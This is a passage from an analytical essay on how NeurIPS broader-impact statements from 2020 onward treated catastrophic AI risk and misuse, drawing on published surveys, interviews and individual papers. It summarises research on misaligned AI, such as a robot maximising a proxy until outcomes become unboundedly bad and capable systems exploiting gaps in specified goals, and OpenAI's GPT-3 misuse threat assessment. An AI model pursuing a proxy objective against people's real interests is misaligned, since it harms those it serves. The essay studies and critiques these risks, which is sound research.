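OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* comes closest to making a general case for severe risk. It expects that as AI systems become more capable, their mistakes will become harder for people to spot and have worse consequences. If both trends continued far enough, nobody would notice a mistake until it was too large to undo. This is a common argument for existential risk from AI, but the paper stops well short of it. Its examples are an inaccurate news summary, which it considers easy to notice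 and fairly harmless, and a car that is less safe because it imitates human drivers. The largest harm it explicitly names is mass unemployment.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* similarly warns that people nearly always leave gaps when they specify a goal, and that a more capable system will be better at finding and exploiting them. But the statement presents this as a reason for doing the research. The negative impacts it lists are the extra energy the method uses and the "unexpected issues" that might follow if nobody closes the remaining gaps in the method's theory. The statement uses the phrase "long-term impact" to describe a benefit, which is that better ways of specifying goals would let society apply capable AI to harder problems.

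This division is reasonable, because NeurIPS asked about the impact of the authors' own work, and a paper that makes AI safer presumably reduces the danger. The self-distillation statement has the same structure. But the division means that a count of the harms authors attributed to their own papers would be lower than a count of all the harms they mentioned, and anyone counting has to choose between the two.

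*Consequences of Misaligned AI* has the widest contrast between paper and statement. The paper models the world as a set of attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. The person tells a robot about only some of these attributes, and the robot maximises a proxy for utility based on those alone. Because resources are limited, the robot can eventually increase those attributes only by reducing others. For example, a robot that runs a video site and was told to maximise advertising revenue may sacrifice the variety of the videos or the well-being of viewers.

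The paper proves that, under two conditions, this eventually does more harm than good. One condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible to sustain or undesirable. The other is that the neglected attributes can fall far enough to outweigh whatever the robot gains elsewhere. The states the robot brings about then become "unboundedly undesirable in the limit", whichever attributes the person mentioned.

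The statement's only example is recommendation algorithms that optimise for clicks and so spread clickbait and misinformation. There was some justification for this choice, because clickbait was a documented problem in 2020 and an unlimited loss in a model isn't a forecast about the real world. Still, someone who read only the statement would not learn that the paper is about unlimited losses. The statement also mentions no harm that could come from the paper's own results.

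Of the five statements, the one in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* is the most specific about ordinary social harms. It names jobs that might be at risk, such as surgery and packing goods for the post, and explains why the benchmark is unlikely to help identity thieves soon. Its example of doggedly pursuing the wrong objective is milder, a company executive who chases quarterly profits at the expense of long-term ones. It notes a weakness of learning by imitation, that a program can't ask what a person meant when a demonstration is ambiguous, but it doesn't discuss what might happen if a powerful system guessed wrong.

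Both this paper and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* acknowledge funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much research on catastrophic risk from AI. Including the paper with the Long-Term Future Fund grant, three of the five papers had support from funders who take the subject seriously. Ignorance of the subject is therefore unlikely to explain the mild wording, at least in these three.

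The number of the five papers that mention catastrophic risk depends on the definition used. None describes harm on the scale of mass casualties. One uses the word "catastrophic". Three warn that the problem grows as AI becomes more capable, but a search for "catastrophic" would miss all three. If alignment researchers rarely described a catastrophe, it is more plausible that researchers in other areas hardly ever did, although five papers are too few to rule out a more direct statement elsewhere.

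The one statement on misalignment that Liu and colleagues quote from 2021 used no stronger language. It comes from a paper on training AI agents to collaborate with people without using data from people. The quoted lines don't describe what a misaligned agent might do or how many people it could affect. They do propose reducing the risks by collecting data on human preferences and using it to "fine-tune and filter trained agents before deployment". Only 26 of the 231 statements that Liu and colleagues coded proposed any way of reducing a harm.

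## How authors described misuse

Authors wrote about misuse more readily than about catastrophe. Many warned that someone might use their work to do harm, but few asked who that might be, how the work would help them, or how many people they could hurt.

### The closing caveat

Nanayakkara and colleagues describe a common form for these warnings, in which a statement mostly discusses benefits and adds a short caveat about possible harm near the end. One of their examples comes from a reinforcement learning paper about keeping a program's behaviour varied while it learns. Its authors list three benefits, all for reinforcement learning research and its applications, and end the statement by writing that "any reinforcement learning method runs the risk of being applied to military activities" and that theirs is no exception.

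The caveat is true, but it would apply to almost any paper on reinforcement learning and planning, a field in which Ashurst and colleagues count 183 accepted papers. Readers can't tell from it whether the new method would be particularly useful to an army, or whether the authors meant supply robots or autonomous weapons.

*ColdGANs* (2020), a paper on training text generators, lists expected benefits such as automatic summaries and personalised tests for students, then warns that malicious actors could use the same technology to spread fake news, impersonate people and deceive them. It ends by describing open research as "arguably one of the best ways to defend against such actors". This may be right for fake news, since researchers who can study a text generator can also build software to detect its output. It is less convincing for attacks that are much easier to carry out than to stop,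 and the paper doesn't discuss whether the misuse it describes falls into that category.

A few authors gave more detail. *TaylorGAN* (2020), also on text generation, mentions that extremist groups can fine-tune a language model, meaning train it further, on texts that express their ideology, which identifies both an attacker and a method. Nanayakkara and colleagues also quote an image-generation team who point out that a tool that makes content easier to create lowers the technical barrier for people who want to create harmful content, such as deepfakes. A modest technical improvement could multiply the number of attackers in this way, and the team could have used this point to start thinking about scale.

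Other papers listed military uses without treating them as a separate problem. *Self-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which speeds up learning by giving a program a suitable sequence of tasks, says that people could apply such algorithms to anything from elderly care and autonomous vehicles to military uses. It says the method's immediate consequences for society are hard to estimate because it would help equally with all of these. A method's generality does make it hard to predict which applications people will choose, but authors can still consider what the worst of them could do.

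### How common the warnings were

Nanayakkara and colleagues did not count warnings about misuse, so the best figure for 2020 is a word count. Ashurst and colleagues found "malicious" 113 times in the 1,898 statements, slightly more often than "healthcare", so at most 6% of statements contained the word. The share that mentioned misuse was probably higher, because authors also described it without using that word, as in the military caveat.

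Liu and colleagues provide a systematic count for 2021, when statements were optional and meant to focus on harms. They wrote a program to search papers and their appendices for phrases such as "broader impact" and "societal impact", and found them in about a third of papers. They read 340 statements to develop categories, then coded a random 30% sample of 231. They looked for signs that authors believed they could address negative impacts and accepted responsibility for doing so.

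| What authors did | Statements (of 231) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed benefits, despite the focus on harms | 84 | 36% |
| Warned about unsuitable applications | 41 | 18% |
| Warned about malicious users | 33 | 14% |
| Proposed a way to reduce a harm | 26 | 11% |
| Wrote that theoretical work has no societal impact | 18 | 7.8% |
| Carried out a measure to reduce a harm | 5 | 2.2% |

Allowing for sampling error, between about 10% and 18% of the 2021 statements warned about malicious users. This doesn't show that concern about misuse had grown since 2020, because the instructions had changed and authors who chose to write a statement may have been more concerned about harm than those who didn't.

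The figures for reducing harm cover harms of every kind, so the number of authors who proposed something against misuse must be even smaller. For example, one of the five measures that authors carried out was a faster algorithm, already part of the paper, which a team working on video analysis offered as a way to address its models' energy consumption.

### Deepfakes and biological weapons

Authors repeatedly described the same few misuses, especially deepfakes, fake news and invasive surveillance, and rarely ranked them by severity. *3DP3* (2021), which presents software for working out what objects are in a scene and how they are positioned, mentions "unjust or inequitable surveillance" in the same sentence as weapon guidance systems that fall into the wrong hands. The authors recommend technical safeguards and honest communication with the public for both. Those measures are sensible,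 but the weapons risk would also call for export controls or secrecy, which the authors don't mention.

Liu and colleagues' mention of biochemical weapons refers to *Directional Message Passing on Molecular Graphs via Synthetic Coordinates* (2021), which improves neural networks that predict the properties of molecules. Its authors write that, like most research on methods, their work could help someone develop "chemical agents and biological weapons" faster. They don't think it has more potential for harm than regular research in theoretical chemistry and related fields. To reduce that potential slightly, they planned to release their code under the Hippocratic License, which forbids uses that violate human rights.

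They did more than most by naming a weapon, comparing their work with the rest of the field and taking a precaution. The precaution, a licence, is weak, as they seem to recognise by writing "slightly". A licence will not deter someone prepared to make a biological weapon, and a competent programmer could rebuild the method from the published paper. The comparison with theoretical chemistry also leaves open how dangerous theoretical chemistry is. Liu and colleagues argue that authors who mention a harm as substantial as chemical weapons should explain why the benefits outweigh it, because otherwise readers have reason to doubt the work's value to society.

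*AEM* (2026) still uses the closing caveat. It presents a way to train language model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Its impact statement begins with the benefits, then says that, "as with any advancement in agent capabilities", the work might amplify risks if people deploy agents without enough oversight. It names possible misuses, including "large-scale automation" and "software manipulation", and ends by calling the work a valuable tool. Agents can do far more than the text generators of 2020, but the description of misuse is about as brief as it was for those systems. One paper can't show how typical this is.

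### Leaving the harm to someone else

Liu and colleagues found that authors who raised a harm often left responsibility for it to practitioners, their subfield or future work, but didn't report how common each was.

One team wrote that practitioners, the people who apply a method to a real problem, "need to pay sufficient attention" to various perspectives on their problem and to the method's assumptions. Liu and colleagues object that such advice gives practitioners a large, undefined task and little help with it. There is still a good reason to give the advice, because a hospital that installs a diagnostic system knows its patients better than the mathematician who devised the algorithm. That reason does not apply to misuse, because asking for care has no effect when the person applying the method is the attacker.

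Authors who pointed to their subfield argued that their paper merely shared the problems of similar work. In one paper about clustering, or sorting data into groups, the authors acknowledged that clustering methods in general have potential issues with fairness and privacy, but did not expect their own research to add any negative impact "beyond what is already known". Liu and colleagues think authors use such sentences to defend the paper and to imply that the problem is too big for one paper to solve. The problem often is too big for one paper, but a subfield has no office or budget, so in practice nobody may be responsible for solving it.

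Others wrote that further research would be essential to minimise harm, but did not say who would do it. Scientific papers often end with a call for further research. Researchers take up the problem when it interests them enough, but they may get less credit for preventing misuse than for improving the method.

Nanayakkara and colleagues studied 300 statements from 2020 and found that 72 (24%) indicated who should act on a recommendation, such as practitioners, companies, policymakers or researchers. Another 22 (7.3%) made recommendations without assigning them to anyone. A few authors took on a task themselves, such as joining policy discussions about their technology.

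Liu and colleagues worry that requiring impact statements could backfire, because researchers who repeatedly write that the consequences of their work are outside their control may come to believe it more firmly. Nobody has tested this, and doing so would require surveying the same researchers over several years.

### What OpenAI wrote about GPT-3

The 4,337-word statement in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, is mostly about bias. The part on misuse has about 700 words, roughly four times as many as an average complete statement.

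The authors borrow their approach from computer security, where analysts identify threats and their potential impacts, assess how likely they are, and treat risk as a combination of likelihood and impact. They then discuss what people could do with the model, who might want to misuse it, and what incentives those people would have.

GPT-3 continues whatever text a user gives it, so "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" considers harmful activities that depend on writing, such as misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays, and pretexting, in which a fraudster invents a story to win someone's trust. Many of these require skilled writers, which limits how much material anyone can produce, and a good text generator would loosen that limit. In OpenAI's tests, people found it difficult to tell several paragraphs of GPT-3's writing from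 a human's, which the paper calls "a concerning milestone".

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, divided the likely attackers by skill and resources. The least capable were people with low or moderate skills who might manage to build a malicious product. To find out what these people were planning, OpenAI monitored forums and chat groups about misinformation, malware and computer fraud. It found a good deal of talk about misuse after it released GPT-2, the previous model, in spring 2019. Since then it had found fewer experiments and no successful deployments, and the talk had tended to follow media coverage. OpenAI concluded that the threat from this group was not immediate, but that large improvements in reliability could change this.

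"Advanced persistent threats" were at the other end. These are highly skilled groups with long-term aims, often backed by a state. They don't usually discuss their plans in public, so OpenAI consulted professional threat analysts, who had seen no change in these groups' operations since GPT-2. The assessment was that language models might not be worth a large investment for them, because nobody had convincingly shown that the models were much better than existing ways of producing text, and methods for controlling what the models wrote were at an early stage.

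The discussion of incentives explains why reliability matters so much. Suppose a disinformation bot writes sensible posts 99% of the time and nonsense the rest. If it writes 10,000 posts, about 100 will be nonsense, and somebody has to check all 10,000 to find them. The bot saves the work of writing, but the checking still limits the size of the campaign. The authors expected researchers to eventually build models consistent and steerable enough to interest malicious actors more.

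This analysis gives evidence and makes a prediction that others could check. Its main weakness is that the evidence about attackers concerned GPT-2, which had less than a hundredth as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as GPT-3. OpenAI also didn't mention that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, which it had reported a year earlier in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). This isn't evidence of attacks, but it does suggest that states were interested.

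"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" does not consider mass casualties. Some of the misuses it lists, such as disinformation and the abuse of governmental processes, might affect a whole country. It defines risk as a combination of likelihood and impact, but nearly all of its discussion concerns likelihood. It does not estimate how many people a successful campaign would reach or what it would do to them. Leaving out mass death was reasonable for a text generator that needed constant checking, but it is harder to see why a statement of this length has no estimate of harm to an election or a court system.

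Outsiders soon found other gaps in OpenAI's examples of misuse. In September 2020, *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* reported that GPT-3 could produce extremist texts in several languages, including antisemitic material in Russian from English prompts. The model needed only a few posts or paragraphs to imitate. OpenAI's examples don't include extremist propaganda, although the much shorter statement in *TaylorGAN* mentions extremist groups. *On the Malicious Use of Large Language Models Like GPT-3*, by the security consultancy NCC Group, points out that the 75-page GPT-3 paper uses the word "security" only once, in an analogy with security threat assessment. OpenAI listed code completion among the model's benefits, but its examples of misuse don't include writing malicious code.

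Experts also had not agreed on who the main attackers would be. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which summarises a discussion of GPT-3, does not settle whether profit-seeking spammers or state disinformation campaigns are the greater concern. When Microsoft and OpenAI later examined how state-linked hackers used their models, they saw the Russian group Fancy Bear researching satellite communication and radar imaging. CyberScoop reported that the companies had not found any significant attacks at that point. Capable groups did become interested, as predicted, but their first known uses included technical research, which OpenAI's 2020 list had not covered.

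### "No radical new capability"

Some authors argued that misuse of their work hardly mattered because people could already do the same things without it. *3D Multi-bodies* (2020) presents a method for reconstructing people's body shape and pose from images. Its authors grant that bad actors might misuse software that understands people. But they think their method is unlikely to help anyone misuse technology "which is already available to anyone", because it improves existing capabilities and "does not introduce a radical new capability".

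This argument is about marginal contribution, the difference one paper makes to a risk given everything already published. One problem is that improving an existing capability can also be dangerous. OpenAI's bot could already write posts. If a later paper raised its reliability from 99% to 99.99%, the number of bad posts in 10,000 would fall from 100 to one. The attacker could then stop checking posts, which would remove the main obstacle to a large campaign.

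*3D Multi-bodies* also applied the argument only to harms. It weighed the possible misuse against legitimate applications of understanding body poses, such as medicine, autonomous driving and assistance for elderly people. Those are benefits of the whole technology, and most would exist without the paper. A fair comparison would weigh the paper's small addition to the harms against its equally small addition to the benefits.

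The argument can also hide a large risk even when every author uses it honestly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 papers gradually make it easier to design a dangerous pathogen. Together they raise the chance of an attack that kills a million people by one percentage point, and each paper contributes equally. One paper then raises the chance by 0.005 percentage points. Each team can truthfully write that it has introduced no radical new capability and that its contribution to the risk is tiny. Someone who read all 200 statements would never learn about the one-in-a-hundred chance. In expected deaths, the total is

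$$200 \times 0.00005 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}000,$$

or 50 per paper. So an addition that looks negligible as a share of the risk can still be serious in absolute terms when the possible harm is large enough. For a harm that affects a few people, the same tiny probability really would be negligible, which makes the argument least reliable for catastrophic risk.

An author who has checked that a capability is already available is right to call the paper's marginal contribution small. If free software already lets anyone design a pathogen, another paper that does so no better adds almost nothing to the risk, and withholding it would protect nobody. If another team would have published the same result three months later, the first paper only brings the danger forward by three months. It would also be misleading for every team to report the total risk as its own effect, because 200 such statements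 would add up to 200 times the real risk.

Researchers and officials later adopted this reasoning in the debate over open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports broad agreement that people should judge the risks of openness against those of existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise treats the added risk as minimal if a model only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

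But the claim needs evidence. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a procedure with six steps for assessing marginal risk:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without the model.
3. Analyse the existing defences.
4. Present evidence of the marginal risk.
5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

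*3D Multi-bodies* covers part of the first step. It makes the specific and useful point that its method can't identify individuals, because it reconstructs bodies and not faces. On the rest, it says only that its contribution is small. Six steps would be too much to ask of every conference paper, but an author could at least name the existing tool that does the same job and state how much better the new one is.

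Even specialists struggle with the full assessment. According to the 2026 framework, most evaluations of open-weight models still don't compare them systematically with existing alternatives, and a comparison at release can't settle how much harm will follow because users can modify a model afterwards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the added risk of open-weight models over closed ones as unclear.

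The estimate of added risk also depends on the starting point. In the pathogen example, each team will find almost no added risk if it compares its paper with the field just before publication. Someone who compares the field before the first paper with the field after the last will find the full percentage point.

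## How the task itself narrowed what authors considered

An author could follow the NeurIPS instructions carefully and honestly without thinking of a catastrophe. The organisers asked about the consequences of a single paper and excused authors who foresaw none. Authors answered after they had finished the research, with little official guidance and usually no training in predicting how technology affects society. These conditions favoured harms that were immediate or that others had already described.

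### Who opted out

Ashurst and colleagues found that 185 statements, or 10% of the total, used the exemption for work without a foreseeable application. They assumed that any statement longer than 60 words was an attempt to discuss impacts, and they read the 361 shorter ones to identify the opt-outs.

| Primary subject area | Papers | Opt-out rate |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% |
| Optimisation | 125 | 24% |
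| Applications | 283 | 2% |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% |
| The other six areas | 1,218 | about 8% |
| All | 1,898 | 10% |

The rate for the other six areas was calculated from the published figures. Counting opt-outs also took some judgement, because some statements were unclear. One team expected no impacts beyond those "well understood by now", and another wrote that its method "brings risk" without saying what the risk was. Ashurst and colleagues found 74 unclear cases and treated 45 of them as opt-outs. The overall rate would be 7% if none of the 74 were counted as opt-outs and 11% if all of them were.

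Opt-out rates differed little by region or employer. They were 11% for papers by academics alone and 7% (only eight papers) for papers by company researchers alone. The rates did vary by subject, and were higher in subjects further from applications, as the wording of the exemption would lead one to expect. If authors had opted out mainly to save effort, the rates should have been fairly even across subjects too.

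Three-quarters of theory papers included a statement, even though NeurIPS had said that very theoretical papers didn't need one. Opting out can't explain much of why catastrophic risk is so rarely mentioned, because the other 1,713 papers did include a statement and hardly any of them seem to describe a catastrophe. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) describes researchers as often opting out of impact statements or treating them as a formality, but "often" is too strong for NeurIPS in 2020.

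Some authors used their statement to argue that they had no consequences to discuss. In 27 of the 300 statements that Nanayakkara and colleagues read (9%), authors said that theoretical work has no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences. In 30 (10%), they expected indirect consequences. Many of the 27 were presumably opt-outs as well, so they can't be added to the count of opt-outs. One team quoted by Boyarskaya and colleagues called its work "theoretical and conceptual in nature and so is its likely current broader impact". This is easy to defend because it covers only current impact, and a theorem rarely affects anyone in the year it is published.

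### General methods

Arguments for catastrophic risk from AI rarely start from a single application. The alignment researchers who published at the 2020 conference warned that badly specified goals become more dangerous as AI becomes more capable, whatever people use it for. A better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training) can make many kinds of system more capable, but it is also the sort of result for which an author foresees no particular application.

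The team that warned in 2021 about chemical and biological weapons was working on molecules, so it needed only a step or two of reasoning to get from its research to a weapon. An optimiser that trains the same networks faster may add to the same risk, but nothing in a paper about the optimiser would make its inventor think of weapons.

The exemption also confuses two questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method has 100 possible uses, each with an independent 1% chance of leading to serious harm. The author can't point to any particular use and predict harm from it. But the chance that at least one of them leads to harm is

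$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

So an author can truthfully say that no particular harmful use is foreseeable even when some harmful use is more likely than not.

Prunkl and colleagues divide the difficulty into two stages. An author first has to work out where people will apply a technique, which is especially hard in machine learning because one technique can serve many purposes. Then the author has to predict how those applications will affect society, which even social scientists and ethicists who specialise in this find hard. For a catastrophic harm, the author would also have to judge how far the damage could spread and whether anyone could stop it.

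Boyarskaya and colleagues mention a second forecasting error besides the failure of imagination. Arthur C. Clarke called it a failure of nerve, and they use the term to mean an inability to imagine entirely new discoveries or technologies. They think this error matters less in AI, because recent advances have accustomed people to the idea that AI can tackle almost any problem. It may matter more for catastrophic risk, since many of the scenarios depend on systems far more capable than those of 2020. An author who pictured only existing systems would have had little reason to mention those scenarios.

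NeurIPS still expects many papers to be foundational research with no application in mind, according to its checklist guidance, reproduced in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026). *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026), a theory paper, says there is no direct path from its result to a specific impact on society "beyond the generic effects of progress in learning theory". Readers concerned about catastrophic risk would want more detail on those generic effects.

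### One paper at a time

According to Boyarskaya and colleagues, authors commonly judged impact only in terms of their own narrow technical contribution. Some authors in Ashurst and colleagues' dataset went further and considered only whether their paper introduced new effects on society. An author who reads the question this way can leave out any danger the field has already created, however large.

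*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) examines language models that reuse the same layers to do more computation before answering. Its checklist answer describes the effects of "this particular work" as negligible but identifies "clear potential negative impacts" in the wider line of research, and the paper discusses these in an appendix. In 2020, an author could have answered the question about the paper's impact without discussing the wider research.

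Interviews suggest that researchers think this way even when they aren't filling in a form. In *That's important, but...*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American universities, nine of them working mainly in AI or related areas. They chose people whose research had led, or could lead, to systems for the general public. This group should have found it easier than theorists to foresee consequences.

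Many of the researchers nevertheless thought their own work was too early or too obscure to cause much harm. A language researcher said that anyone who wanted to generate fake news at scale "probably wouldn't even have used our model". Nearly all said the technology they were developing might lead to future work, and none could say at what stage they would need to investigate the consequences of their research. If every team waits for a later stage, a line of research can go from first idea to dangerous product without anyone examining it as a whole.

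Company researchers are closer to products, but this did not solve the problem. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024) interviewed 25 researchers, nearly all then working at technology companies. Many believed that their research affected society only when a product team used it. They often couldn't find out when or how this would happen, and left the assessment to the product team. Their view also leaves out the risk that someone outside the company will read the published paper and misuse the method, which the product team cannot assess.

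### After the research was finished

All 20 researchers in Do and colleagues' study said it was important to consider unintended consequences, but none did so proactively. They considered them when they had to fill in a form, such as a grant application or a conference's ethics statement, or after something had gone wrong. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none. One complained that conference statements make researchers think about such issues "when they are writing" and not "when they are designing studies".

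An early objection can be easy to act on. Before one doctoral student had put much work into a research idea, the student's adviser rejected it because it could have harmful uses.

Boyarskaya and colleagues cite a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1982. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but can't predict its social consequences. Once the consequences are clear, changing it is expensive and slow. Authors wrote their NeurIPS statements when it was too late to choose another project but still too early to see what people would do with the results.

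Most of the researchers in Do and colleagues' study had learned about consequences from experience. Eighteen had seen their work have unintended effects, and 13 described how this had influenced later decisions. One changed research topics after strangers on Reddit raised a problem with a project. Another team released a demo of a prototype, and spent nights fixing it after the public sent it more than a million hostile test inputs. Researchers can learn about offensive output this way because the first few cases do limited damage, but they can't safely wait for the first case of a catastrophic harm.

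Some participants also believed that someone else had already checked for problems. Several relied on their institutional review board to catch harmful effects, although US rules bar these boards from considering effects on society at large. Junior researchers assumed that their advisers would notice problems, while several professors thought courses had taught their students to handle ethical questions.

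### Less than two hours

The best evidence on how authors approached the statements comes from Abuhamad and Rheault, who surveyed 50 researchers online. Of the 37 who had submitted to NeurIPS, the vast majority spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one hour. Only six had help from outside the author team.

Almost 90% of the submitters found it unclear how reviewers would decide whether a statement was adequate. Yet 16 of the 37 were confident or very confident that theirs was, and almost half said it had not been challenging to write. Predicting the social effects of a new algorithm is hard, so these answers make most sense if many authors did an easier task, such as naming a likely application and a well-known risk.

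Some respondents who worked on theory found the exercise speculative. Other respondents saw it as bureaucracy and did not take it seriously, or felt unqualified. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Someone who regards forecasting as fiction has a reason to leave out the most speculative harms first, which in 2020 would have included most catastrophic ones. Others supported the requirement, some because it forced researchers to reflect.

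Of the respondents, 44% thought "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement and 56% did not. Those who worked on theory were split about equally. This is weak evidence that theorists opted out more often because of the exemption and the nature of their work, rather than because they were more hostile to the idea.

The survey can't give precise estimates for the whole conference. Abuhamad and Rheault recruited people through email lists, Slack channels and social media, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. It also included only 37 submitters, while the conference received more than 9,000 submissions. The short time they reported spending on their statements is still plausible, because half of all accepted statements had 138 words or fewer.

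The official guidance did little to clarify the task. Ashurst and colleagues found that some authors discussed only benefits to society, some only effects on their technical field, and some other matters, such as reproducibility. Some authors followed the template's four prompts closely and would probably have answered a fifth about mass casualties or large-scale misuse, though perhaps only to say that it did not apply.

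When Abuhamad and Rheault asked what would have helped most, 92% of respondents wanted examples of statements. Examples would make writing easier, but they could also further narrow the range of harms authors consider. One respondent expected the statements to become routine because authors could look at previous years' papers for "inspiration". If those papers mostly discuss bias and privacy, authors who copy them will too. A collection of examples would have to include some unusual harms to avoid this.

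A more basic problem was lack of training. Prunkl and colleagues point out that computer scientists typically haven't learned to forecast social effects and can't be expected to know the research on it. They compare the requirement to asking ethicists or social scientists to state whether a concept such as fairness can be computed efficiently. The comparison is a little unfair because, as they acknowledge elsewhere, computer scientists know better than most people what their methods can do and where they fail. But this knowledge helps mainly with the first stage, identifying applications and technical risks, and much less with predicting how a government or a criminal group will respond.

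Tools for the second stage exist, but none of Do and colleagues' participants had used them. One is Envisioning Cards, a set of prompts about a technology's long-term effects on different people. Deng and colleagues explain that most impact assessments are for products with a clear use and are harder to apply to research whose uses are still undecided. They developed a template for researchers with the help of 16 specialists, and 15 research interns then had a week to try it on their own projects. NeurIPS authors had nothing comparable, and most of them spent less than an afternoon on the task.

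### The nanoscience pilot

The earlier British trial with nanoscientists helps separate these causes, because its organisers avoided some of the weaknesses of the NeurIPS design. *Responsible Innovation* (Owen and Goldberg, 2010) describes how the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) ran the trial among applicants who wanted to use nanoscience to capture and use carbon dioxide. According to a council workshop summary (EPSRC, 2010), both nanoscience and geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, were known for large uncertainties about their wider effects.

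Applicants wrote their risk registers before the research began, and the council explicitly asked about wider effects and how uncertain those effects were. Peer reviewers read the registers, and the funding panel treated them as a secondary criterion. Yet applicants left out future effects on society. They listed mainly dangers to researchers' health from making and handling nanoparticles. Owen and Goldberg note that applicants could identify and manage these dangers with reasonable certainty.

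So asking earlier and more explicitly was not enough. The applicants' preference for risks they could be fairly sure about looks like the same habit that led NeurIPS authors to write about efficiency and accuracy. But their need for funding could also explain it, because it gave them a reason to present their projects as safe. Mentioning a laboratory hazard with a standard precaution does little damage to an application. The pilot can't distinguish the effect of this motive from the effect of the task's difficulty.

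Some applicants did better by bringing in outside specialists and planning to assess effects as the research went along, so they didn't have to predict everything at the start. Authors writing a conference statement can't assess effects this way, because the project is over and nobody returns to the statement when the first applications appear.

Delegates at the council's workshop agreed that this kind of assessment should cover whole research programmes rather than single projects. Their reasoning would apply at least as well to machine learning papers, which are usually smaller than a funded project. Someone assessing a programme could ask what 50 related results would make possible together, which no NeurIPS author had to answer.

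### Why bias and privacy still appeared

Authors did discuss some harms that were hard to foresee. Bias and privacy were the most common social themes in the sampled statements, though both kinds of harm are hard to predict from a paper's method. For example, nobody can tell from a new clustering algorithm whether a bank will use it to discriminate against borrowers.

NeurIPS prompted authors to think about bias, both in the template and in the call's examples of ethical grounds for rejection, which Ofer's post quotes. Neither mentioned privacy, yet authors raised it almost as often as bias, so the prompts can't fully explain what authors discussed. News coverage can't fully explain it either. The 2018 proposal listed disrupted careers among the harms already in the news, but only 6.3% of the sampled statements discussed labour.

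Machine learning researchers already studied bias and privacy as technical problems, with definitions, measurements and partial remedies. An author didn't need to predict who would use a model, or when, to write that it might reproduce biases in its training data. Such a sentence was short, colleagues would recognise the problem, and there was research to cite. Catastrophic risk also had a literature, but few authors outside alignment research would have known how to connect it to their own results in a sentence.

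Authors were also willing to speculate when the harm was familiar. The reinforcement learning team that warned of military uses had no particular weapon in mind, and it could have written an equally vague sentence about losing control of advanced AI. The difficulty of forecasting therefore helps explain why authors kept to well-known harms, but it is a weaker explanation for why those harms, and not others, had become well known.

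To test how much the task mattered, researchers could ask one group of authors about the foreseeable consequences of their latest paper and another about the worst plausible outcome of their whole field. If the wording and scope of the question were the main obstacle to discussing catastrophe, the second group should mention it far more often. If authors thought such outcomes far-fetched, or believed in them but preferred not to say so in print, the two groups' answers would differ much less.

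## Incentives, reputation and what researchers privately believed

An author who left catastrophic risk out of a 2020 statement may not have believed in it. Another may have believed in it but seen no connection with a paper on, say, sorting photographs. A third may have seen the connection but kept quiet for fear of what an employer, a reviewer or colleagues would think. Readers can't tell these explanations apart from the statements alone, because all three authors would have written the same thing, but the explanations predict different things about other evidence.

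| Explanation | Confidential surveys | Papers that bear directly on the risk | Statements without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | Most researchers give catastrophe almost no chance | Few mentions | No more mentions than usual |
| Irrelevance | Many give it a real chance | Frequent, plain mentions | No more mentions than usual |
| Silence | Many give it a real chance | Few or guarded mentions | More mentions than usual |

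NeurIPS published every statement with its authors' names, so nobody can check whether researchers would have written something different anonymously. The five alignment papers discussed earlier bear directly on the risk, yet their wording was guarded. That is easier to explain if researchers were holding back their views than if they thought the risk was irrelevant to their work. But these papers presented work meant to reduce the danger, so their authors may have had little reason to describe it at length. Authors probably had different reasons, and all three explanations could be partly right.

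### Pressure from employers and colleagues

Prunkl and colleagues write that researchers may feel psychological, social or institutional pressure to stress the benefits of their work. Authors may then favour writing about minor risks, or risks "that do not threaten their own or their organisation's interests". Company researchers may feel this pressure most, because their employers have commercial and legal reasons to play down certain risks. For example, if a product later hurt someone, a lawyer could quote the developer's own published warning.

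This was a hypothesis, because Prunkl and colleagues had no data on what authors had left out. They asked conference organisers or independent researchers to examine whether institutional incentives appeared to influence the statements. They also wanted the research community to look for ways to reduce the reputational and legal consequences of naming a risk.

Privacy was a common theme in the statements of company papers as well as university ones, which suggests that commercial interest alone did not determine what authors wrote. In 2020, complaints about privacy and biased algorithms were a practical problem for companies such as Google and Facebook, while human extinction did not threaten anyone's revenue. An author who wanted to protect such an employer therefore had more reason to avoid mentioning privacy than extinction. This is only moderate evidence, because some of the mentions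 were presumably promises to protect privacy, which an employer would welcome.

An employer might also dislike talk of catastrophe because it invites regulation, but social pressure is a more likely explanation because it applies in universities too. Someone who warns of human extinction in a paper on image classification risks looking unserious to the people who will later review their grant and job applications.

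Prunkl and colleagues also mention motivated reasoning, the tendency to find arguments for what one would like to be true. Incentives can therefore lead researchers to disbelieve in a risk, as well as to keep quiet about it. A researcher whose career depends on rapid progress in AI may sincerely conclude that the progress is safe, and would say so even in a confidential survey.

### Company papers and university papers

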